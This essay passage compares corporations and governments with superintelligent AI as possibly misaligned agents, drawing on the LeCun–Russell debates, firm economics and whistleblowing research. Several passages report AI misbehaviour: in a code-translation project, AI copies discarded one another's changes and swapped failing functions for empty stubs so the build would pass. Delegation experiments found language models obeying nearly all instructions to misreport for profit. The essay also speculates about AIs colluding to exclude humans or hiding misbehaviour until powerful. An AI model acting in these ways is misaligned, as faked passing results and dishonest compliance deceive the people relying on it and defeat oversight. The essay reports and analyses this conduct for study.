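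LeCun then added that the control of corporations and governments "occasionally fails, which is a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". This comparison makes AI look less urgent partly by making corporations and governments look more dangerous. If failures to control them threaten humanity's existence, the law's record with powerful entities is hardly a reason to relax about adding more of them.

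Zador's simpler argument against Russell was that a robot that isn't all-powerful takes a considerable risk if it attacks humans, because they will retaliate, so killing them is rarely its best plan. Most companies obey the law for a similar reason, whatever their managers think of it. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in the model as he defined it. Zador's argument supports optimism for as long as retaliation remains a serious threat. Grace recognizes this limit too. She thinks people can live with some goals because society keeps them in line through incentives, as it does with most people who would otherwise do harm. But she thinks this range of goals is probably smaller for more capable creatures such as advanced AIs.

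LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this to show that designers can correct objectives when problems appear. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. It was presumably still optimizing some fixed objective, he said, inside a company built to maximize profit, so "we cannot switch it off". Facebook did make a correction, but the company was correcting its own system, and the system was already in use.

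Russell also doubted that law could reach every kind of harm. Pollution is fairly easy to measure, so governments can tax it unless the polluter is too powerful. Putting a price on manipulating what people want and believe is much harder. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, observed that very powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. He suggested penalizing companies that hurt the common good even when they break no explicit law, and preventing any person, company or AI from becoming too powerful. He suspected that a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem would satisfy LeCun but not Russell.

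The subject returned in 2023, when LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). He summarized LeCun as believing that superintelligent machines would pose no risk because corporate law exists, and called that view obvious nonsense. Some readers thought the summary unfair. They took LeCun to mean that people would see a danger coming and stop, and he had written that, at worst, people would fail to make the systems safe and so would not deploy them. One reader concluded that the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and whether a company like Meta would stop when it should.

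That seems the better reading, and it makes corporate law less important to the argument. Another reader imagined a company with a button that would either multiply its revenue by ten or destroy the Earth, with equal chances. He was sure the company would press it, which is doubtful, since its directors would die too. But he was right that a new law would come too late, because legislators usually tighten the rules for companies after a disaster, and they would not survive this one.

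LeCun also argues from engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a conference session, reports him saying that future systems will have built-in guardrails and be safe by construction, much as careful design and regulation made aircraft safe. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he compares scientists working with AI to professors supervising doctoral students. The systems may be better at research than the people directing them, but "we will still be their boss". This assumes that the systems will do as they are told, which is what is in dispute.

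*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes building compliance with legal rules into the design of AI systems. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to be subject to law, but also to use contracts and courts for their own purposes and to take part in making law. If he is right, LeCun can't treat the law as a fixed constraint on AI agents.

### Competition and simple rules

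The programmer Kevin Lacker thinks people could live with an artificial superintelligence (ASI) even if nobody had solved alignment. Matuschak summarizes Lacker's reasoning in three steps in *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?* Corporations and governments are already smarter and more powerful than individuals. People can give AI systems incentives to compete with one another, as they do with these organizations. And people can set some rules, such as "no violence".

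Competition can keep an ordinary firm in check. If a cat food company stopped making cat food and tried to take over the world, it would soon lose its customers to rivals, and the state would stop it. A misaligned AI might similarly face opposition from other AIs.

Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for learning, doubts every step of Lacker's argument. He answers the first with "Sort of?" and says it doesn't match his actual worry about superintelligence. On the second, he sees no particular reason why a balance of power among AI systems should benefit humans or even spare them. Cat food companies compete in ways that benefit their customers because they need the customers' money, but two logging companies can compete just as fiercely without benefiting the monkeys in the forest. Lacker therefore needs to explain why the AIs would keep needing something that humans can withhold.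 Yudkowsky has argued that superintelligences could coordinate well enough to form a coalition that excludes humans, in which case humans would have no part in the balance of power.

Matuschak says that simple rules are very difficult to define in practice and that this was the point of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, a book of stories about robots that obey a few general laws with unexpected results. The rule "no violence" works tolerably well for companies partly because judges interpret it and police enforce it. With a misaligned superintelligence, someone would have to interpret and enforce the rule against a more capable opponent.

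### Governments as the fairer comparison

Lacker and LeCun both mention governments alongside corporations, whereas Grace's reductio uses only corporations. One reply to her argued that leaving out governments makes the comparison too easy. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and if the greatest danger from AI comes from the most powerful systems, those systems should be compared with the most powerful human organizations.

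Governments have a worse record than companies. They have built nuclear arsenals that many people consider a grave danger to humanity, and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have also seized great power and brought disaster on large numbers of people. Companies may look safer partly because governments would never let them keep nuclear weapons.

If "government" replaces "corporation" in Grace's argument, the conclusion is no longer plainly absurd, because many sensible people regard nuclear-armed states as an existential threat. The comparison is also a problem for Lacker's argument. Rivalry may have kept any single government from ruling everyone, but it also led states to build their nuclear arsenals, largely out of fear of one another. Governments are also supposed to serve their citizens, so on paper their goals are better than a company's.

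No government has ever ruled the whole world, and none seems to last forever. The reply's writer thought it plausible, though not probable, that new technology could end both patterns. He was unsure whether the history of governments supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

### What survivors can observe

Humanity's survival is also hard to use as evidence that firms are safe. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post wrote that regulators can get away with chasing one corporate failure after another because none has been existential, and then added, "Yet." Nobody would be left to record an existential failure, so any history people can read will show that no firm destroyed humanity, whether firms are safe or people have merely been lucky.

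An invented example shows how much this might matter. Suppose one person believes companies have a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and another believes the chance is 0.1 per cent. The chance of humanity surviving the 182 years since the Joint Stock Companies Act is about 16 per cent on the first view (0.99 to the power of 182) and about 83 per cent on the second. Survival would ordinarily favour the second view by about five to one. But if we should count only histories that contain somebody to look back, the chance of finding that humanity survived is 100 per cent on both views, and the long record favours neither.

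Counting that way is controversial. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Even on the stricter view, survivors can learn from disasters that stop short of extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses, and a process capable of killing everyone would probably have caused several such catastrophes first. No company has caused anything on that scale, although the East India Company raised armies and took over large territories. So the survivorship problem makes the fact that people are still here much weaker evidence, but it leaves most of the other evidence that ordinary firms are not on the verge of killing everyone.

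That evidence is harder to extend to AI because it relies on smaller disasters coming before large ones, and an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to misbehave might give no such warning. The history of governments is also less comforting than that of firms, because it already contains the near misses that survivors of a dangerous process would expect to find.

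## The reply that firms are not superintelligent

One reason corporations may not destroy the world, according to Grace, is that they aren't smart enough. Someone who stresses this can agree that firms have bad goals and still think we can learn little about superintelligence from their record. Human brains do a firm's thinking, and adding more of them helps far more with some tasks than with others.

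### What a firm does better than its members

According to Arbital, firms have most of the abilities that make people formidable because they consist of people. They can reason about any subject, plan with the wider world in mind, and understand human psychology well enough to deceive. But a firm far outperforms its best member only when many people can work on a task at the same time. In aircraft design, for example, one team can spend years on the wing while others work on the engines or the wiring, so the best airliner Boeing could design is probably far better than the best any one of its engineers could design alone.

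Miles makes the same point about SpaceX and rockets, and adds that specialization gives a firm superhuman breadth of knowledge but not superhuman depth in any one field. No single person could know as much about both engines and aerodynamics as SpaceX does, but the engine is still only as good as the engine designers can make it.

Other tasks can hardly be divided among people. Arbital's example is Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when the best players were still human. The company could have entered its strongest player, but advice from thousands of colleagues would not have improved the moves much, and the world champion would still have won.

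Something close to this experiment took place in chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each of Black's moves by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months. Arbital and Miles both use the game to show that combining many people doesn't produce strategic genius, though it evidently helps. Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game, and very few of the voters could have challenged him alone. Voting is also a crude way to pool skill. A firm could have put its best player in charge, but it could not have played much better than that person.

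Arbital also applies two stricter tests. An agent is epistemically efficient if nobody else can predictably spot errors in its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if nobody can point out a better way for it to pursue its goals. Firms fail both tests. A company's share price often falls right after the company does something stupid, so outsiders recognized the mistake before the managers did. An internal prediction market, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, could improve a firm's estimates, but very few firms run one, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. There is no known equivalent for improving strategy. Large companies often choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would have chosen, and sometimes worse than their chief executive would have chosen alone.

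Firms are fairly easy to anticipate because an outsider could think of the same plans, unless a firm's researchers have discovered something secret. A regulator can therefore at least imagine what a firm might try, whereas a superintelligence might use tactics that no human has imagined.

Firms also do little to improve their own thinking. They can hire better people or reorganize departments, but they can't redesign their employees' brains, and attempts to make everyone think better often produce only more internal rules. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* takes the opposite view. It counts an organization's computers as part of the organization, and argues that organizations have goals and a great deal of power to achieve them. The AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser had objected that organizations are less versatile than a person. Counting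 the computers seems fair, but a person can own a computer too, so a firm with computers should be compared with an individual who has one. The firm's advantage then depends again on how well the work can be divided.

### Picking the best of many ideas

Miles built a simple model of how much a group can gain on work that can't be divided, such as finding a strategy. Each person proposes one idea and the group keeps the best. Idea quality is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The expected score of the best of n ideas is 100 + 20m, where m is the average largest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people m is about 0.56, and for a thousand it is about 3.24.

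Miles simulated the model instead of solving it, and the results he gives in the video don't fit his assumptions. He reports 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. Those figures would suit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, not 20. A fresh calculation gives higher scores:

| People | Best idea, if ideas are independent | Best idea, if ideas have a correlation of 0.5 |
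|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 |

Miles's conclusion still holds after the correction. A thousand people typically reach a score that one person would reach only about once in 1,700 attempts. But expanding the workforce eight-million-fold, from a thousand people to all of humanity, adds only 63 points.

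The independent column overstates how well firms do, as Miles acknowledges. Colleagues have read the same reports and often had the same training, so their ideas resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the variation in quality comes from what everyone shares, and a firm that picks the best idea gains from only the other half. The 20 in the formula shrinks to 20 × √0.5, or about 14, and the best of a thousand ideas falls from 165 to 146, which is lower than the best from a hundred people who thought independently.

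The scores have no natural unit, so an idea that scores 165 isn't necessarily 65 per cent more valuable than an average one. If a few ideas are worth thousands of times as much as the rest, as may be true of inventions, a large group gains much more than the table suggests. But the group still can't come up with an idea that none of its members could have had.

### Recognizing the best idea

Someone also has to notice which idea is best. Miles illustrates this with the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to an expert commentator, but it more or less won the game. Miles thinks a company playing Go would never have made that move. Even if an employee had suggested it, the people in charge would have rejected it, because good players knew that nobody plays there.

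Judging an idea is often easier than having one. Anyone can tell that a rocket design was bad after the rocket explodes. But finding the flaw in the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a good rocket, and a firm that can judge designs only by building them will not be able to build and test a thousand of them.

Expert judges are also inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one in 2014 and one in 2021. In each, two committees separately reviewed the same papers. Half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

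Suppose managers' errors in judging ideas have a standard deviation of 20, as large as the spread in the ideas. If a thousand people have independent ideas, the one the managers choose will have an average quality of about 146, down from 165. If the ideas also have a correlation of 0.5, the figure drops to about 126, which is roughly what seven people with independent ideas would achieve with a judge who made no errors.

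Information may also get lost before it reaches the managers. According to *The UFAI among us*, information passes easily from the top of a company to the bottom, but much less passes upward, and companies are even worse at piecing together many weak patterns. In Miles's model, every idea reaches the decision-maker intact, but in a real company a junior engineer's best suggestion may reach the board as one line in someone else's summary, or not at all.

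### Throughput and latency

How fast a firm is depends on whether you measure throughput, the amount of work it finishes in a given time, or latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Miles explains the difference with two ways of sending a terabyte of data. A dial-up connection at 56 kilobits a second starts delivering almost at once but takes about four and a half years to finish. A disk sent by post takes two days to arrive, with all the data on it. The post has far higher throughput but much worse latency.

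Miles compares firms to a disk sent by post, which carries a lot of data but arrives slowly. A big company can answer a million customer letters in a week, but it may need a month to decide on a new refund policy because the decision has to pass through several people in turn. It can't decide faster than those people can read and think, and meetings usually slow it down further. According to AISafety.info, no number of people could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move.

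Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for machines with many processors, shows how much extra workers can help. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest evenly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days of work have to happen in sequence, ten people can finish it in 19 days and a hundred in just under 11. A thousand people need slightly more than 10 days, and no workforce can finish in 10, so the speed-up never reaches tenfold. This calculation overstates how fast firms can work, since it ignores the time that a thousand people spend keeping one another informed.

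An AI could also shorten the sequential part. If all the work is thinking and each worker thinks ten times as fast, the 10 days become one. But some sequential work isn't thinking. If 5 of those 10 days are spent waiting for a component to arrive, the work takes at least 5 days however fast the workers think.

Miles suggests that slowness is a large part of why corporations can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move quickly enough to deal with them. To keep the comparison simple, he set aside firms that use AI themselves. That was reasonable in 2018, but a firm whose software makes decisions without waiting for a person no longer makes those decisions at human speed.

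### Prices in American shops

If firms were instrumentally efficient, an outsider with good data could not find them easy profits. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) reports that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although their customers and local competitors differ widely. It estimates how strongly shoppers in each place respond to prices, calculates the most profitable prices, and finds that the median chain was giving up about $16 million a year by not charging them.

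Suppose a chain buys jars of coffee for $2 each. At a price of p dollars, its shop in a rich district sells 100 − 10p jars a day and its shop in a poor district sells 80 − 10p. The best prices are $6 in the rich district and $5 in the poor one, which yield daily profits of $160 and $90. If the chain charges the same price in both shops, the best price is $5.50, and the total profit is $245 instead of $250. A loss of 2 per cent on one product is easy to overlook, but it recurs every day and the chain may sell thousands of products.

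DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss several explanations and emphasize managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. Inertia would be a failure to optimize, but concern for the brand might not be, because customers who discover that the shop across town charges less may feel cheated and leave. Uniform prices might also soften competition, or managers might reasonably doubt that they can measure demand shop by shop. If any explanation other than inertia is right, the true loss is smaller than $16 million and may be zero. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that differences in average prices between chains were about what profit maximization would predict, so the chains weren't setting prices carelessly.

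If inertia is the main cause, the finding shows that chains can fall short on easy work as well as on hard strategy. This counts against Arbital's account as well as the view that firms are ruthless maximizers. Setting prices in hundreds of shops is easy to divide among many people, so it should be among the tasks a firm does best. The chains had plenty of people to do the work, but apparently nobody was responsible for changing the policy.

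Firms can do harm even when they fail to maximise profit. The factory in the earlier example would still pollute the river if its owners missed the most profitable output by a tonne or two. Evidence that firms miss profits is a reason not to treat them as examples of superintelligence, but it hardly weakens the case for regulating them.

### Two AI projects from 2026

A real project now illustrates the contrast with AI. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments, and he wanted it in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. He estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would need about a year. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with one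 engineer supervising and about 64 copies of Claude working at a time. It would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new one, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. One copy of Claude then translated each file, two others that saw only the result looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. They then fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling and ran Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version once every test passed. It introduced 19 known faults, all of which his team has fixed.

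Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the year of human work is his own estimate. Still, his figures suggest that most of the time saved came from having 64 workers instead of 3. Sixty-four copies working for 11 days comes to about 700 copy-days, and three engineers working 230 days each comes to 690 engineer-days. Each copy, running day and night, therefore did about as much per day as he would expect from an engineer. Firms can also use many workers, but Sumner could not have hired 64 engineers who already knew Bun thoroughly, whereas every copy of Claude could read the same guide and start at once.

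Kirgis and colleagues gave AI much less tidy problems. They had AI agents work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one agent per question, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a certain kind of model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for experiments.

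Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their problem was poor judgment. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on thin evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to find didn't exist. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

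The agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats and made smaller claims instead of starting again. Recognizing bad work, the skill that Miles's managers lack, was evidently not enough to produce good work. It's also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

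Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, so any bias they have runs opposite to Sumner's. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. When they repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its whole budget in just over two days and failed in similar ways. Stronger models may do better, and this is easy to check because the design uses unpublished papers, which researchers keep producing.

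Bun's tests probably explain much of the difference between the two projects. The old program defined the right answer, and more than a million checks could show where the new one differed from it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also singles out the test suite in explaining how AI could automate so much of the work. In Miles's model, the tests gave Sumner a nearly infallible judge that cost almost nothing to run, which a researcher with an open question doesn't have.

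### Whether groups of AIs escape these limits

Arbital's imagined paperclip maximizer can make perfectly cooperative copies of itself as more computing power becomes available. Sumner's copies cooperated less well. Minutes after they began translating the whole program, one set aside everyone's unsaved changes, another restored them, and a third ran a command that discards such changes. Later, when told to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, much as a finance chief cuts research to meet an earnings target. But Sumner stopped each habit by editing the instructions, and all the copies followed the new rule within hours, faster than most managers can change the habits of 64 people.

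Copies may produce less varied ideas than people do, because two copies of one model differ only in what they have read and in the randomness of their output, while even two engineers from the same university differ in many other ways. If the copies' ideas had a correlation of 0.8, the best of a thousand would score about 129, slightly less than the best of ten independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation in the projects above. Developers can lower it by mixing models or by giving copies different instructions. The copies that checked Bun's code found errors partly because Sumner had hidden the translators' reasoning from them.

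A better model would improve the best idea far more than extra copies would. A firm can't hire anyone better than the best people alive. If a future model's average idea scored 170 on Miles's scale, a single copy would usually beat the best of a thousand people, and it would not need a manager to choose among their suggestions. AISafety.info similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, even though Einstein succeeded.

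A commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* disagreed, seeing no reason why human-level minds, organized cleverly enough, couldn't match a deeper or even a faster mind. In principle he is right about depth. People with pencils can carry out any calculation a computer can, so a large enough crowd could run an AI model by hand and produce the same ideas. Suppose the model needs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word. If all 8 billion people did one operation a second, without errors or delays, they would produce a word about every two minutes. The crowd would be as clever as the model, but nobody in it would need to understand what the crowd was writing. Real firms instead rely on their members' own understanding, so they are limited by it.

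AI might also be able to improve itself in ways that firms can't, since engineers can alter a model's workings directly and a model can help them. In a modest test of this, Kirgis and colleagues gave the logs of their failed pilot runs to Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than the one running the agents, and asked it to improve the software that guided the agents. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems. However, Anthropic had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research, so an unrestricted one might have done better.

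## Firms are made of people who disagree, and AI may replace them

Human brains limit how clever a firm can be, and they may also limit how badly it behaves. Two of Grace's reasons why companies haven't ruined the world are that they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, and that they don't consistently pursue one goal. Either reason could be true without the other. Crooked employees wouldn't restrain their firm out of conscience, but it might still do outsiders little harm if they spent their time stealing from one another. Decent people could also all work together on a harmful plan if none of them felt able to object.

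### Why a firm has trouble pursuing one goal

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, complained that economists treated the firm as a "black box" that maximizes profit, without explaining how people with conflicting aims could produce that result. Their account starts from self-interested individuals, and so from the principal-agent problem, in which shareholders are the principals and managers are the agents who make decisions for them.

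This problem creates agency costs, which are the sum of what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the residual loss. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

Suppose a company jet costs $100,000 a year more than ordinary flights, and the manager values its comfort at $40,000. A manager who owned the whole company wouldn't buy the jet. One who owns a quarter of the shares bears only $25,000 of the cost, so buying it leaves him $15,000 better off and the other shareholders $75,000 worse off. They would pay an auditor $20,000 to prevent this, but not $90,000. Sensible owners therefore tolerate some waste, and Jensen and Meckling argue that a manager's failure to maximize the firm's value is consistent with efficiency.

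The same problem recurs at every level, because the manager can't perfectly control the vice presidents, and the vice presidents can't perfectly control their staff. Owners therefore have to pay to make the firm pursue profit more single-mindedly, and at some point they stop paying for further improvement.

Jensen and Meckling went further. They called the firm a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and compared its behaviour to that of a market. They thought it as misleading to attribute intentions to a firm as to the wheat market. If they are right, it is a mistake to call a corporation a misaligned agent, because it isn't an agent at all. But evolution optimizes without intentions, and a market can too.

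In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, whose goals emerge from continual bargaining. The sales department wants plenty of stock, the finance department wants little, and the factory wants long runs of the same product. Firms cope by giving departments separate targets, accepting results that are good enough, and attending to conflicting goals at different times. A company may cut costs in spring and deal with the resulting complaints in autumn without ever working out how much money avoiding a complaint is worth, which a profit maximizer would have to do.

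Cyert and March also observed that firms usually give members of the coalition more than is needed to keep them, an excess they called organizational slack. Managers get bigger staffs and workers get easier schedules in good years, and the firm takes some of this back in bad ones. Slack can pay for a scrupulous manager's river filter, but it also gives the firm reserves of effort to use when it is in trouble. Someone who watched a company only in a prosperous year would therefore probably underestimate how ruthless it is.

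### How a board can adopt a view that its directors reject

Some philosophers think a group can be an agent despite this conflict. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs and goals and can act on them. He argues that if scientists can't explain an entity's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it is one. Economists explain firms this way, and a profit-maximizing firm may fit the textbook picture of a rational, self-interested actor better than any human does. Even bitter disagreement among members doesn't undermine the argument, as long as the group's overall behaviour can't be explained without treating the group as an agent.

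Jensen and Meckling thought the profit-maximizing firm belonged to a theory of markets and explained little about what happened inside firms. The retail chains that DellaVigna and Gentzkow studied looked like profit maximizers when compared with one another, but not when examined shop by shop. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts the philosophers' theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals evolved to coordinate their intentions.

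Another of List's arguments, developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011), concerns what happens when a group has to form consistent judgments. Suppose the chemical factory's three directors are deciding whether to install a filter. They all agree that the company should install it if and only if it would work and the company can afford it.

| | Would it work? | Can we afford it? | Should we install it? |
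|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. Most directors think the filter would work, most think it is affordable, and most oppose installing it, although they have all agreed that a working, affordable filter should go in. Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee consistent answers to several logically connected questions if it decides each question separately, treats all members and questions alike, and accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member.

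A board that wants to act on reasons has to give up one of these requirements. It could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows from them, in which case it would install the filter even though Ben and Carla oppose it. If the regulator also had to approve the filter, and each director doubted a different one of the three conditions, every condition would pass by two votes to one. The company would then install a filter that all three directors think it should not install.

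Few boards vote like this, but a large company can do something similar without voting. Engineers confirm that a product works, accountants that it will make money, and lawyers that it is legal. The product may then go on sale without anyone deciding that selling it is a good idea. The directors' example involves a filter, so a firm's position can also be better than its members' own. Either way, we can't predict what a firm will do from how decent its employees are.

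In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List concludes that some groups can bear responsibility for their actions over and above their members' responsibility. His later paper extends the idea to AI and suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence, since both involve non-human agents with goals. When such an agent does harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible. List therefore wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of moral agency or somebody has accepted liability. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

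List's comparison is more useful for questions about responsibility than about danger. His definition of agency is broad enough to include fairly simple robots, so two agents in his sense can have little else in common. In particular, a group agent still needs people to carry out its decisions, and any of them might refuse.

### Whether employees speak up

It is hard to find out how often employees refuse, because an accountant who declines to falsify an invoice may end the matter there, and no researcher will hear about it. Whistleblowing leaves better records. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by somebody other than the company's own management, employees exposed about 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent,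 and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American market regulator, only 7 per cent.

Employees did better than the professionals whose job was to look for fraud, but they still missed, or kept quiet about, most of it. Many had good reasons for silence. In 82 per cent of the cases in which the whistleblowing employee's name was known, the employee claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

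Money made a difference. American law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of what they recover. These suits are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of health care frauds but only 14 per cent of those in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many people who know about a fraud would report it if doing so didn't ruin them.

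These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that about two thirds of corporate frauds normally escape detection. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and revealed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If they are right, employees who know about wrongdoing stay silent even more often than the earlier study suggests. Neither study can measure how many frauds never started because somebody refused to go along.

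Volkswagen shows how a company can carry on despite objections from its own staff. In 2006 its engineers were struggling to build a diesel engine that would satisfy both American customers and new American emissions limits. They designed software that detected official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide eventually contained the software.

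According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, engineers objected to the software in autumn 2006 with support from their immediate supervisors. They took the matter to a more senior manager, who told them to continue and not to get caught. In 2012, other engineers worked out that some cars were running in test mode on ordinary roads, which was damaging the cars' parts. Their superiors encouraged them to keep the secret, and the company later made the software better at recognizing tests by having it track the position of the steering wheel.

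The exposure began outside the firm, when researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on the road and reported the discrepancy in 2014. Volkswagen staff then misled regulators for more than a year, until August 2015, when an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California officials part of the truth. As the investigation approached, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted documents.

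Staff objected at the start, and one of them helped to end the deception. In the nine years between, enough employees did as they were told to keep it going. Managers can face personal liability for such orders, but the man who gave this one evidently expected to escape it. Several people at Volkswagen were willing to object to their superiors, which left the decision with those superiors, but for years nobody was willing to tell a regulator, which would have taken the decision away from the company.

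This is discouraging evidence about ordinary wrongdoing, but it is weaker evidence about a catastrophe, because diesel fumes didn't threaten the engineers or their families in any way they would notice. People would probably put up much more resistance to an order that would kill everyone in the building if it succeeded.

### When an AI receives the order

People may give a machine different instructions than they would give a person, and the machine may respond differently. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game that psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time earned the most.

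When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a simple computer program an explicit rule, such as "report a six when the roll is a two". When they chose example data to train the program instead, half were honest. In the last version, they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The results were similar whether or not people had to delegate the task.

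Setting the dial resembles the way managers set targets. A finance chief can demand a certain profit without asking how a department will reach it, and everyone can later say that nobody ordered anything improper. The experiment suggests that vague instructions like these make people much more willing to ask for dishonesty, though it tested this only with stakes of a few cents.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions called for some cheating, and people didn't ask for significantly more cheating from AI than from humans. Many of the 975 people who acted as agents reported the rolls honestly when told to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more if they complied. By contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with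 79 per cent.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35 per cent tax went to the Red Cross, so anyone who cheated took money from a charity. Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

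Warnings reduced the cheating, but mild ones reduced it only a little. In the die game, three of the four models still usually cheated after a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of each instruction worked best. A company that wanted honest AI could add such bans, but it would have to anticipate every kind of cheating, and a company that wanted its AI to cheat could leave them out.

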